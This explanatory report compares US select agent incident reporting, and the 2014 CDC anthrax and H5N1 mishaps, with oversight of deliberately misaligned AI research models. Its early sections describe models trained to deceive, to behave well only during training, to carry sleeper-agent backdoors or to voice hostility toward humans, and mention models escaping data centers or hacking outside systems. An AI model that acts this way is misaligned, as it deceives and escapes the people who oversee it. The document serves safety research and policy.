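# Mandatory reporting of laboratory incidents after the 2014 CDC anthrax and H5N1 mishaps, and what it implies for misaligned AI research models

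## What is a laboratory incident report, and why is it compared with reporting on misaligned AI models?

A laboratory incident report is an account, sent to a safety office or a regulator, of an event in which a hazardous material escaped control, exposed someone or went missing. US laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must by law report such events to the federal government immediately. In 2014, two mishaps at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, involving anthrax and H5N1, a dangerous strain of bird flu, showed how this reporting can fail.

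Some AI researchers now train models to deceive, cheat or turn hostile so that they can study such behavior. Sooner or later someone will mishandle or leak one of these models, or one will behave in a way nobody predicted. Whether pathogen laboratories' duty to report incidents would also suit these events depends on how similar the two kinds of hazard are.

### Select agents and biosafety levels

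A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on the US government's list of those that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. The list includes the poison ricin and the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Working to Keep Laboratories Safe and Secure* (2025). The program (FSAP), run jointly by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, regulates who may possess, use and transfer select agents. Laboratories keep them because studying them leads to better detection, vaccines and treatments for the diseases they cause.

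Two acts of Congress created the present system in 2002. The select agent list held 68 agents and toxins in August 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), and the two agencies must review it at least every two years. In 2022, 234 institutions and 8,516 people were registered. Each institution with select agents must write safety, security and incident response plans, and the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services can fine those who break the rules.

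Most American rules on laboratory safety are guidance or conditions of federal grants, and they generally don't cover privately funded research. The select agent rules apply equally to companies, universities and government laboratories, because the duty depends on the agent, whoever pays for the work. This makes them the more interesting precedent for AI, since private companies do much of the relevant research.

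Biosafety levels (BSLs) grade the protection that laboratory work requires, from 1 to 4, and each level adds to the one below it. At BSL-1, staff handle microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, usually on an open bench. BSL-2 is for agents of moderate hazard. The laboratory restricts entry during work, and staff use a safety cabinet or similar equipment for any step that might splash or release droplets into the air. BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, and it requires a specially engineered room. BSL-4 is for exotic agents that carry a high risk of life-threatening infection, often with no available vaccine or treatment.

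The institution and the lead scientist choose the biosafety level after assessing the organism and the planned experiments. Select agent work requires at least BSL-2. In 2022, 187 registered institutions had BSL-3 laboratories and eight had BSL-4 laboratories. The national totals may be higher, since laboratories without select agents need not register. A biosafety level is a judgment made in advance about how dangerous the work will be, and incident reports are one of the few ways to find out whether that judgment was right.

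### What a report is for

Registered laboratories must promptly report any theft, loss or release of a select agent, and a release can be as small as a needle-stick or a spill, according to the CDC's *Select Agents and Toxins*. The most urgent purpose of reporting is to protect the people at risk. If a technician pricks a finger through a glove, a prompt report gets the technician to a doctor before symptoms appear, when treatment has the best chance of working, and warns colleagues and family who might catch the disease.

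The same report can also help other laboratories that use the same needles or follow the same protocol. If it is detailed, they can change their practice before they have an accident too. A quick but vague report is of little use to them.

Incident reports are valuable to a regulator because many of them together can reveal a pattern. Ten spills during the same procedure at ten institutions point to a flaw in the procedure. An institution that reports far more spills than its peers may have a training problem, or may be more honest. If reporting is incomplete, the regulator cannot tell whether a laboratory with few reports is safe or is not reporting its incidents.

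### What a misaligned research model is

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly to bring the model's output closer to what the developer wants. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A model is misaligned when its behavior serves goals that conflict with those of the people who build or use it. A misaligned research model is one that researchers deliberately train to show a harmful disposition so that they can study it. They also call it a "model organism of misalignment", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists use to study processes that are hard to study in people. Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for this practice in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which later work dates to 2023 and credits to Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

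Researchers rarely build a misaligned model from scratch. They usually fine-tune an existing model, continuing its training on a smaller set of examples chosen to instill the disposition they want, and then test whether the disposition has taken hold. According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), coherent misalignment does not arise without fine-tuning on misaligned data.

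*Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes one experiment in which researchers instruct a model to tell users that it hates them, and mark each conversation as either training or deployment. The model reasons in a private scratchpad, which the researchers remove before scoring its answers. They then train it in the ordinary way to be helpful, harmless and honest, so hateful answers reduce its reward. After training, they switch the mark to "deployment" and check whether the model again says it hates users. If it does, it behaved well only while it was being trained. The researchers plan to start with this much prompting and then remove one part at a time, to learn how close to normal training conditions the failure can occur.

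The best-known published example of recent years comes from Jan Betley of Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, and his colleagues. They wanted to study a model trained to write insecure computer code, which attackers could exploit. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that when a researcher asked the model for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AIs should enslave humans and rule the world. When asked for a wish, it replied, "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me." Betley called it "a totally accidental finding". Researchers now refer to the effect as emergent misalignment, and they train models to show it on purpose.

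Anthropic researchers argue for building deliberately misaligned models mainly because such models help test methods of detecting deception. A model that deceives well will also pass tests for deception, so a clean result on an ordinary model proves little. If researchers make a model deceptive themselves, they know beforehand that it is deceptive and can check whether a given test detects this and whether a given remedy works. Hubinger and colleagues did this in the 2024 project "Sleeper Agents", installing deceptive behaviors in language models and measuring how well the behaviors persisted. Hubinger discusses the project in episode 39 of the interview podcast AXRP (2024).

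The 2026 work on consistency training illustrates the value of testing training methods on misaligned models. Consistency training teaches a model to give matching answers across variations of a question, and developers are starting to use it as a standard step. It suppressed the bad behavior in models trained to exploit flaws in their scoring, but worsened flattery in models trained to flatter users. A developer who tried it only on well-behaved models would have had no reason to expect this difference.

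It is unclear how far such results carry over. *How to train your model organism* (Szablewski et al., 2026) reports that conclusions about a research model's inner workings depend strongly and unpredictably on how it was trained. The Anthropic researchers had conceded from the start that misalignment they instilled deliberately might arise differently from misalignment that emerges on its own. They advised making many kinds of research model and trusting only the findings that hold across them. If others follow that advice, the number of misaligned models in storage will grow.

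### The comparison with dangerous pathogens

Researchers who study dangerous pathogens and those who study misaligned AI models both create or keep a hazard on purpose, because they think studying it under control is safer than meeting it unprepared. The comparison rests entirely on this similarity, and it is fairly loose for ordinary select agent work, since anthrax occurs naturally. It is closer for gain-of-function research, in which scientists change an organism to give it a new or stronger ability. According to the Congressional Research Service, the term entered public debate in 2011 over two H5N1 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health. US policy has since focused on a narrow part of the field, experiments that could make a potential pandemic pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity.

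Some of the people who draw this comparison work on AI safety themselves. *Three types of model organism* sorts research models by purpose. Worst-case models are for stress-testing a safety method, and natural ones show what a realistic training process can produce by itself. For constructed models, researchers try as hard as they can to build the kind of AI they fear, such as one that schemes toward a goal of its own. The post says this third type "looks a bit like gain-of-function research". An older forum question, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, asks whether anyone should do such work and, if so, with what precautions. It also notes that under a ban, nobody could try out a safety method on dangerous test cases before it was needed.

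A much broader version of the comparison has appeared in political commentary. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, likens AI development in general to virus research that the government funded without adequate safeguards. He wants mandatory reporting of adverse AI incidents rather than a funding ban like the one the White House ordered for gain-of-function work in July 2026. Mandatory reporting, he argues, would mean the public does not have to rely on companies' goodwill. He does not discuss misaligned research models, so his argument supports reporting on them only indirectly.

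One commenter replied to the forum question that "gain-of-function" in biology covers only a few specific functions, such as the range of hosts a virus can infect, and that a bacterium altered to make insulin would not count. On this view, the term means nothing for AI until someone lists the dangerous functions. Another commenter wrote, "All technological development is gain-of-function research on matter." This commenter thinks what counts is how dangerous the gained function is. Both objections are fair, and they would narrow the comparison without ruling it out.

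In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) objects that comparing AI developers to virology laboratories flatters the developers. Her satire imagines virology laboratories that behave like AI companies, with repeated leaks, late admissions and boasts about how dangerous the product is. She points out that real virologists work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, while AI developers answer to no comparable system.

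Some alignment researchers reject the parallel for a different reason, the most important one for research models. A new pathogen may never exist unless a laboratory makes it, but they argue that misalignment is likely to appear in powerful AI anyway, so creating a small amount under controlled laboratory conditions adds little danger and may give early warning. How persuasive this is depends on how likely one thinks accidental misalignment is. The argument also addresses only whether to do the research, not what to report when it goes wrong.

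*Model Organisms of Misalignment* responds to the charge of adding danger by arguing that the models of the day were too weak to do serious harm and that fine-tuning would not make them much more capable. As long as nobody released them, it argues, the remaining risk was that a model might manipulate its handlers or break out of its data center. This argument was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models that had been instructed to attempt advanced hacking broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Borelli counts this among AI's "lab leaks". Those were not misaligned research models, but a research model inherits the abilities of the model it starts from, and the starting models have become much stronger.

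### Where the comparison strains

A laboratory that counts its vials can tell when one is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original file in place. The difference is not absolute, because pathogens multiply too, and a trace of a culture can be enough to grow more. Computers can also log who opened a file, which freezers mostly do not. Still, the owner of a leaked model cannot recall it, and deleting the original does not affect the copies.

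Even if the training examples get out without the weights, someone with a suitable public model may be able to use them to make a similar research model at home. Quanta Magazine describes it as easy to build a malicious AI by training it on unsavory content. A slower route, mentioned in the forum question, is that code and text researchers post online can end up in the training data of later models, including models unrelated to the experiment.

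Biosafety levels are based on how an agent reaches the body, how ill it makes someone and whether a treatment exists. These criteria don't apply to an AI model, which cannot infect people. Stored weights do nothing until someone runs them, and a researcher who works with a hostile model does not endanger others by going home afterwards. The people at risk are more likely to be outsiders, such as a company whose systems a running model has entered or the targets of someone who has obtained a copy. They may not know that the experiment exists, so a report can protect them only if someone tells them.

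Incidents are harder to define for misaligned models than for pathogens. A laboratory worker falling ill with the disease under study is clearly an accident, but when a model trained to deceive deceives its testers, the experiment has worked. A rule that required a report for every harmful output would flood the regulator with reports of successful experiments, while a rule that exempted all behavior in research models would have missed the insecure-code model, whose makers expected bad code but not threats. Whether a harmful output counts as an incident therefore depends on what the researchers predicted before the test, and outsiders can check this only if the researchers wrote it down.

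## What must a US laboratory report, to whom and how fast?

For pathogens, federal law requires laboratories to report the theft, loss or release of any agent on a published list. They must give notice immediately and submit a written form within seven calendar days. It is harder to say what counts as a release and when the reporting period begins.

### Where the duty comes from

Congress created the reporting duty in the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, after the anthrax mailings to news organizations and senators in autumn 2001. Within the joint program, the CDC handles agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) handles those that threaten animals and plants. The act also requires an annual report to Congress on the notices the government receives.

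As it stands in the U.S. Code, the act calls for mandatory training in the notification requirements for people who handle the agents, people who routinely work close to the laboratories, and the administrators who oversee them.

The two agencies implemented the act in three nearly identical sections of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). 42 CFR 73.19 covers agents that threaten people, 9 CFR 121.19 those that threaten animals, and 7 CFR 331.19 those that threaten plants. Some agents, including anthrax, appear on both the human and the animal lists. A laboratory may notify either the CDC or APHIS.

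### The three events

A theft is an unauthorized taking of a select agent, and a loss is a failure to account for one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release*, a laboratory must report either one even if it later recovers the agent or identifies who was responsible. It therefore cannot wait a few days to see whether a missing vial turns up.

The Federal Select Agent Program traced eight of the nine losses reported in 2024 to record-keeping errors, such as using or destroying an agent without updating the inventory. The rule requires laboratories to report a loss first and explain it later, so the laboratory alone does not decide whether the loss is harmless.

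The duty to report begins "upon discovery". If a technician doing an inventory in June cannot find a vial that was recorded in a freezer in January, the laboratory must notify the government immediately, but it has not broken the reporting rule by not doing so earlier. The rule sets no limit on this discovery lag. The program limits it only indirectly, by requiring accurate inventories and inspecting laboratories.

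A release occurs when an agent causes an occupational exposure or gets outside the primary barriers of the biocontainment area. The CDC's regulations define occupational exposure as any "reasonably anticipated" contact with the skin, eyes or mucous membranes, contact through pierced skin, or exposure by inhalation that may result from an employee's duties. They do not define "primary barriers", which laboratory staff generally take to mean the protection closest to the agent, such as a safety cabinet.

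An incident can meet the definition even if nobody falls ill and nothing leaves the building. The program's examples of causes include a bite from an infected animal, a torn glove or other failure of protective equipment, and a spill outside a safety cabinet. A spill that stays inside a working cabinet and touches nobody would not meet the definition. Near misses like this stay within the institution unless it chooses to share them.

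Someone must still decide whether an exposure took place, and the definition is hard to apply because it describes contact that might result from a job, not contact that has just occurred. Some laboratories report when in doubt. Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, and they and the program agreed that 42 of these had carried minimal or no risk of exposure.

The rules also exclude agents that are no longer alive and toxins that are no longer toxic. Someone who decides that a sample is dead is therefore also deciding, perhaps without noticing, that incidents involving it need not be reported. The CDC's 2014 anthrax mishap began with such a decision. Under the current rules, an inactivated sample is generally exempt from regulation only if the laboratory used a validated procedure and a test confirmed that no living agent remained.

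An unexpected scientific result is not a reportable event. If an experiment made a pathogen far more dangerous than predicted, but the pathogen stayed in its container, the reporting rule would not apply. The program can require prior approval only for dangers that someone has foreseen, and it does so for a few "restricted experiments." These include giving a select agent resistance to a drug when this could make the disease harder to control, and creating certain hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. In 2024 the program received and approved two requests for such experiments, both to make versions of botulinum toxin by genetic engineering.

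### The immediate notice and Form 3

A laboratory gives the first notice by telephone, fax or email. What it must contain depends on the event:

| | Theft or loss | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Name and identifying details, such as the strain | The same |
| Quantity | Estimate of the amount stolen or lost | Estimate of the amount released |
| Time | Estimate of when it happened | Time and duration |
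| Place | Building and room | Building and room, and where the agent went (inside, outside, the waste system) |
| Other people | Law enforcement agencies that the laboratory has told or intends to tell | Number of people at the institution who may have been exposed |
| Danger and response | Not required | Hazards posed and actions taken |

The plant version in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the same details about a release, except for where the agent went. Several entries are estimates, so a laboratory has no reason to wait for exact figures. None of the entries covers the cause, so the first notice does little to help other laboratories prevent the same accident.

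The rule does not define "immediately" in hours. Elsewhere, the same regulations give federal law enforcement agencies 24 hours to report seizing Ebola virus or one of several other especially dangerous agents. A fixed limit is easier to enforce because an inspector can compare the time of the event with the time of the report. "Immediately" sounds stricter, but it leaves room to argue about when someone knew enough to call.

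The laboratory must then submit a full account within seven calendar days on APHIS/CDC Form 3, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft of a Select Agent or Toxin*. It must sign the form and send it once, to either agency, by fax, by email or through the program's online system.

Under the human-health rule, the laboratory must also immediately notify the appropriate federal, state or local law enforcement agencies of a theft or loss. The animal version in the Code of Federal Regulations does not separately require this, although the notice must still list any agencies that the laboratory has told or plans to tell. The difference matters little in practice, because the program passes every reported theft or loss to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). It also passes on other security problems, which in 2024 included a trespasser at one institution and a suspected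 phishing email.

The text on releases requires a laboratory to report only to the federal government. It does not mention the police or require the laboratory to tell exposed workers, their families, neighbors or the local health department, though other duties may. With a pathogen, the people most likely to be harmed usually work in the building and already know about the accident.

### Who has to report

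The rule applies to any "individual or entity", from a sole proprietor to a federal agency. So the CDC's own laboratories must file the same reports as any other laboratory, and they file them with a program that the CDC helps run.

Each registered institution must name a Responsible Official with the authority to make it comply with the regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* requires this person to first pass a federal security check. A registration covers one physical location, where the Responsible Official must be able to carry out the job. If the official leaves, the institution must tell the government immediately, and it may keep using select agents only if it appoints a government-approved replacement. Turnover is common. In 2024, 230 institutions held registrations, and the program approved 46 registration changes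 involving a Responsible Official.

The Responsible Official is responsible for compliance, but the rule's wording also covers an individual who discovers the event, so a technician who finds a broken vial cannot assume that the duty to report belongs entirely to someone higher up.

Laboratories that encounter select agents unintentionally must report too. A hospital laboratory may grow bacteria from a feverish patient's blood on an open bench and learn days later that they cause tularemia, a serious infection people can catch from animals. The laboratory need not register if it destroys the sample or transfers it to a registered institution within seven days of identifying the agent, but it must keep the agent secure until then and report any theft, loss or release. Unregistered laboratories filed 190 of the 273 release reports in 2024, so a requirement limited to registered institutions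 would have missed most of them.

The diagnostic laboratory must also report finding the agent, even if nobody has made a mistake. It must submit a separate form, the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 4*, within seven days, and for certain agents it must also notify the program immediately. The government learns from these reports where dangerous material has appeared, which it could not learn from incident reports alone.

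### Penalties and how often the government uses them

If inspectors find a serious departure from the rules, the program can invite the institution to adopt a corrective action plan, a voluntary schedule for fixing the problem that the program monitors. An institution that declines is expected to fix the problem within 30 days or risk its registration. The program can suspend a registration in whole or in part until the institution corrects the problem. In the worst cases it can revoke the registration, and the institution must then stop using its select agents, secure them and dispose of them as instructed.

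The program refers cases for possible civil penalties to the health department's Inspector General or APHIS's investigative service and does not impose fines itself. It notifies the FBI of possible crimes.

Enforcement rarely goes that far. In 2024 the program did not suspend or revoke any registrations. One institution began a corrective action plan. The program referred one other matter to the APHIS investigators for failures in inventory and record keeping, and it referred none to the health department's Inspector General. Since 2015 it has referred between zero and seven institutions a year.

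The program regards the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most institutions follow the rules. This is reasonable for things inspectors can see, since the program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some of them unannounced. The small number is much weaker evidence that institutions report incidents, because an unrecorded needle-stick may leave no trace for an inspector.

Workers can bypass their employer, because the Inspectors General of both departments run confidential systems through which anyone can report a safety or security concern about select agents. These systems have received no more than five reports a year since 2015. Either few people have concerns that their institution won't address, or most people with such concerns don't know about the systems or don't trust them.

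### The separate duty to the National Institutes of Health

A second reporting duty comes with funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research. Institutions that receive NIH money for research on recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA or RNA that scientists have joined together or manufactured, must follow the agency's guidelines for that research. According to the Congressional Research Service, the guidelines then also cover the institution's privately funded projects of this type. Each institution must have an Institutional Biosafety Committee, a local panel that reviews the research.

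Under the current rules, which NIH (2026) compares with a proposed replacement, an institution must report significant problems, violations, and significant research-related accidents and illnesses within 30 days. It must immediately report overt exposures at BSL-2, such as a contaminated needle piercing the skin, and overt or potential exposures at BSL-3 and BSL-4.

Select agent reporting depends on how dangerous the government considers the organism, while NIH reporting depends on whether it has been engineered. The NIH duty also covers breaches of procedure, so an institution may have to report an experiment that went as planned if its committee never approved it. NIH recommends a template but accepts reports in any format, and the public can obtain them through a freedom-of-information request. NIH enforces the duty mainly through the threat of withdrawing or denying funding.

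Both duties can apply to the same accident. If a student at an NIH-funded university pricks a finger while working with a genetically modified strain of the plague bacterium, the university must immediately notify both the Federal Select Agent Program and NIH.

### What neither rule covers

Many accidents with dangerous organisms trigger neither duty. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not a select agent, except for deliberately made hybrids that carry virulence genes from the earlier SARS virus. A company that studies the natural virus with its own money therefore doesn't have to report a worker's infection under either system, and neither does an NIH-funded university if nobody has altered the virus. The Congressional Research Service found that the select agent rules are the only federal rules on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable legal penalties, but those rules cover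 only listed agents.

Small amounts of listed toxins also fall outside the rules. A lead scientist may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering. The program can exclude a weakened strain if an institution asks, but it refused the one new request it received in 2024, for a strain of African swine fever virus.

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, the government removed five agents from the list on January 16, 2025, including three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people. Institutions had registered these three with the CDC more often than any other agents. Exposure to them no longer requires a Form 3, so a fall in reported releases after 2024 would not show that laboratories had become safer.

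### Changes under way in 2026

In July 2026 the Trump administration issued a government-wide policy on high-risk research. According to the health department's summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, it replaces earlier federal frameworks and covers research based on its potential consequences rather than a limited list of pathogens. Researchers, institutions and agencies must identify and manage the highest-risk projects before the government funds them. The policy therefore mainly affects whether work should go ahead, while the reporting rules cover what happens afterwards. Judging research by its consequences can catch a hazard that no list includes, but only if someone predicts those consequences correctly.

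The draft policy that NIH published on August 19, 2026 would change incident reporting more directly. It would replace the existing guidelines and cover all biohazards, including natural organisms that cause human disease. It would apply at any institution that receives NIH funds, even to research that others pay for (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). Research on the unmodified COVID-19 virus at an NIH-funded university would then come under NIH rules.

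Under the draft, institutions would have to report to NIH any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including potential exposures. They would also report confirmed or possible laboratory-acquired infections, releases that could endanger the community, and violations at any biosafety level. The current guidelines require immediate notice of an overt exposure at BSL-2, but under the draft, institutions would generally report a BSL-2 incident to NIH only if the worker needed treatment specific to the agent, beyond basic first aid. They would handle less serious events themselves. NIH's comparison lists what institutions must report but gives no new deadline.

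The draft would also make NIH's incident template compulsory and require institutions to post every report on a public website, including those not sent to NIH. A standard form would make it easier to compare accidents across institutions. Posting would let other laboratories read about accidents without filing information requests, but it might also make institutions hesitate to record embarrassing ones.

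The proposed policy would still not cover companies that take no NIH money. NIH asks only for ideas on how to encourage voluntary compliance in their research. It is accepting comments until October 19, 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

The Federal Select Agent Program is planning a smaller change to deal with agents that laboratories discover but have no record of holding. Laboratories have had to report these discoveries on Form 3, although they fit none of the three reportable events. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by a compliance-training company, describes a Federal Register notice of September 8 that reports at least 100 such discoveries in unregistered facilities since 2003. Nobody had taken charge of some samples after the scientists they belonged to left.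 Others had outdated names or had sat unused since long before the rules existed.

The proposal would require anyone who finds an unregistered select agent to report it immediately, whether or not the institution is registered for other agents. A new Form 6 would record how the material got there. The CDC estimates that all of the program's data collection, including the new form, would take 8,919 hours a year nationwide, roughly the working time of four or five full-time employees.

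In January 2024, the CDC (2024) proposed a rule that included a section on discovered agents, and APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024) proposed parallel changes. That December, the CDC finalized only the changes to the list of agents and left the rest for separate action. Comments on the new form are due by November 9, 2026.

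## What happened at the CDC laboratories in 2014?

In the summer of 2014, the CDC disclosed two mishaps in its laboratories. One laboratory had moved anthrax samples that might still have been alive into rooms without suitable protection. Another had unknowingly sent the H5N1 bird flu virus to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. Neither mishap caused any known illness. By the CDC's account, staff reported the anthrax mishap as soon as they discovered it. Reporting the H5N1 shipment took 47 days, largely because it did not look like a "release".

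### The anthrax samples

The CDC created its bioterrorism response laboratory in 1999 to support a network of about 150 laboratories that test for biological threats. In 2014 the laboratory's scientists wanted to know whether a machine that identifies bacteria by their proteins could detect anthrax faster than conventional tests. The machine was in a BSL-2 laboratory, so they had to kill the bacteria at BSL-3 before moving them.

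The CDC (2014) reconstructed what happened next by interviewing the scientists and reading their procedures. On June 2 the laboratory's supervisor asked for advice from colleagues who had used the machine on *Brucella*. They soaked the bacteria in formic acid for 10 minutes and then added a second chemical. To check for survivors, they spread a little of the mixture on a plate of nutrient jelly and waited 48 hours for growth. The method worked for *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax bacteria form spores, which are dormant cells that can survive chemicals that kill growing bacteria.

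On June 5 a scientist who was fairly new to the laboratory tried the method on anthrax and seven other select agents. A second scientist asked whether filtering the samples might affect the machine's readings, so they filtered only half of each one. After the samples had been in the acid for 10 minutes, the scientists put a little of each half on its own sterility plate, 16 plates in all. The first scientist had discussed the method with the *Brucella* team by telephone and believed afterward that a 24-hour wait was enough.

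By June 6 nothing had grown on the plates. The scientist moved the samples to a BSL-2 room next door and, on one or more days between then and June 12, took portions to two other CDC laboratories. The samples had been in the chemicals for 24 hours when they left BSL-3, but the material on the plates had been treated for only 10 minutes. Growth on a plate would therefore suggest that the samples might contain live bacteria, but would not prove it.

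The scientist had planned to sterilize the plates in an autoclave, a steam sterilizer, and throw them away on June 6, but the autoclave door was hard to open, so the plates went back into the incubator. On June 13 the second scientist took them out and saw growth on the plate of unfiltered anthrax. The CDC conceded that nobody would have discovered the problem if the scientists had sterilized the plates as planned.

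The incident was therefore discovered only seven days after the first transfer, but this was luck. If the autoclave door had opened, no one would have discovered the incident, and a duty to report "upon discovery" would never have applied. APHIS inspectors had noted a broken autoclave that March during an inspection that included this laboratory, according to a staff memo for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on “Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident”* (2014).

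After the discovery, the CDC and a Michigan state laboratory tested the chemicals and found that they killed growing anthrax cells. The CDC also treated 50,000 spores for 24 hours, and four colonies still grew. The agency concluded that live anthrax might have left a BSL-3 laboratory, but that staff were extremely unlikely to have come into contact with it.

The CDC attributed the incident mainly to the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff. It also found that the supervisor had asked for dangerous strains when harmless ones would have worked, since the machine can identify only the species. A 2012 journal article had already reported that formic acid did not sterilize anthrax, but neither the supervisor nor the scientist knew the literature well enough.

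The same laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent live anthrax to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a private laboratory, believing the samples were dead. It then introduced quality checks and required the lead scientist's signature before anyone shipped or transferred DNA from select agent bacteria. Staff did not follow these steps in 2014 because the samples were protein extracts, not DNA. According to the House committee's memo, the scientists involved in 2014 had not worked there in 2006 and did not know about the earlier mistake.

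### When the regulators and staff learned about the anthrax

The CDC says that after the discovery on June 13 it "immediately" told its Responsible Official and its own division of the Federal Select Agent Program. APHIS's associate administrator told Congress that the CDC notified APHIS later, on June 19 (Dick, 2014, *Testimony of Dr. Jere Dick*).

These accounts are compatible, because notifying the CDC's division alone would have satisfied the rule. However, the two agencies had agreed in October 2012 that APHIS would lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories, to keep oversight objective. APHIS, the intended outside check on the CDC, therefore learned of the incident six days after the CDC's own division did. The earlier date also comes from the CDC itself, since the House committee's memo took its facts from the CDC's report.

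The delay mattered because the cleanup was going badly. The CDC closed the laboratory on June 16, but Dick testified that people without approval to handle select agents could enter potentially contaminated rooms until at least June 17. APHIS inspectors arrived on June 23, four days after APHIS heard of the incident.

Many CDC employees also learned of the incident late. Two employees went to a hospital emergency department on June 13, but some scientists who worked near the affected rooms found out only when they saw colleagues closing and decontaminating laboratories. The CDC admitted some staff had serious reservations about telling people widely before gathering and checking the facts. It concluded that it should have communicated earlier, even with incomplete information. Congress and the public did not hear about the incident until June 19. The next day the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden,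 apologized to employees for the delay.

The CDC had trouble working out who might have been exposed to the anthrax. Some employees had followed colleagues through secure doors without swiping their own cards, so the entry records were incomplete. On June 20 the Lincoln Daily News reported that around 75 people were being offered a 60-day course of antibiotics and a vaccine. The House committee's memo later put the number of potentially exposed staff at 84. In his testimony to Congress, *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, Thomas Frieden said the CDC had recommended antibiotics for 81 people. By June 30 the CDC had decided that only about half of those 81 could have been exposed, and it told the rest they could stop taking the antibiotics.

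APHIS criticized the CDC's reports on the incident as inaccurate, inconsistent and incomplete. The reports omitted where some vials were stored and at first gave the wrong number of possibly contaminated specimens. Some such errors are inevitable if a laboratory must report before it understands what happened, and regulators who treat honest early mistakes as violations give laboratories a reason to delay reporting.

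### The H5N1 shipment

The second mishap began months earlier, in a CDC influenza laboratory. According to CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014), the laboratory received two kinds of bird flu on January 15. One was an H9N2 strain that causes only mild disease in poultry and is not a select agent. The other was a form of H5N1 that can cause severe illness in poultry and people and is a select agent.

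On January 17 one scientist put both viruses into cell cultures to grow them. The scientist later described working on the H9N2 first, decontaminating the safety cabinet and then working on the H5N1. These steps take at least 90 minutes. Electronic door records and a sign-out sheet showed that the scientist left the suite only 51 minutes after last visiting the freezer, and that time included a shower and a change of clothes. The scientist admitted rushing to get to a noon meeting. The laboratory was also under pressure to produce data for a World Health Organization meeting on flu vaccines that February.

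The CDC never established exactly how H5N1 got into the H9N2 culture, because nobody had kept notes of the work and the scientist could not remember the details almost six months later. It concluded that the contamination most likely happened on January 17, because the contaminating virus was genetically identical to one of the two H5N1 strains the scientist had handled that day. A prompt report in May would have helped little in finding the cause, since the work was already four months old, and laboratory notes would have been more useful.

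On January 23 the Department of Agriculture's poultry research laboratory in Athens, Georgia, asked for H9N2 to use in a vaccine study on chickens. The CDC sent a sample on March 12, and it arrived the next day, according to CDC's *Timeline for Influenza H5N1 Incident*. Staff had checked that the sample contained H9N2, but they did not routinely check for other flu strains. The chickens then died in a way that H9N2 could not explain, and genetic tests showed that the sample was contaminated with H5N1. On May 23 the Athens laboratory told the leader of the CDC team, who confirmed the contamination that day.

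The discovery lag, from January 17 to May 23, was 126 days. The reporting lag, from May 23 to July 9, was 47 days, as the news moved slowly up through the CDC:

| Date in 2014 | Who learned of the contamination | Days since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| May 23 | The CDC team lead | 0 |
| June 23 | The branch chief, and then a second CDC team that was using the virus | 31 |
| July 2 | The director of the Influenza Division | 40 |
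| July 7 | The division's lead scientist for select agents | 45 |
| July 9 | The Responsible Official, the Federal Select Agent Program and the CDC's leadership | 47 |

The second team had received some of the H9N2 before anyone knew it was contaminated. It used the virus to test flu drugs and grew more of it for experiments on mice. On June 23 its leader emailed the first team about strange results, suspecting an error in the second team's own work. The first team's leader called the branch chief the same day. The timing suggests that the email prompted the call, though the CDC did not say so.

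The H5N1 does not appear to have infected anyone. Federal rules required the CDC to handle all foreign bird flu viruses, mild or severe, at BSL-3 with extra precautions. Staff at the CDC and the laboratory in Athens therefore worked under conditions suitable for H5N1 even though they thought they had H9N2. These precautions protected people for months before anyone could have reported the problem.

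### Why the team lead did not report it

The team lead first thought about the colleague in Athens, who had wasted time and money because of the CDC's mistake. When the lead later considered the select agent rules, the event did not seem to be a release, since the virus had stayed in suitable laboratories. The CDC found no sign that the lead had deliberately delayed reporting it. The Athens laboratory also gave no indication that it planned to report the event.

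The rule's definition of a release supports this reading. "Loss" arguably fitted the case better, because for four months the CDC could not have accounted for the H5N1 hidden in its H9N2 samples. The CDC's report did not discuss this possibility and classed the event as an unauthorized transfer, because moving a select agent between institutions requires advance approval. Some of the virus had also moved within the CDC to an animal facility that was suitable for H5N1 but not registered for select agents.

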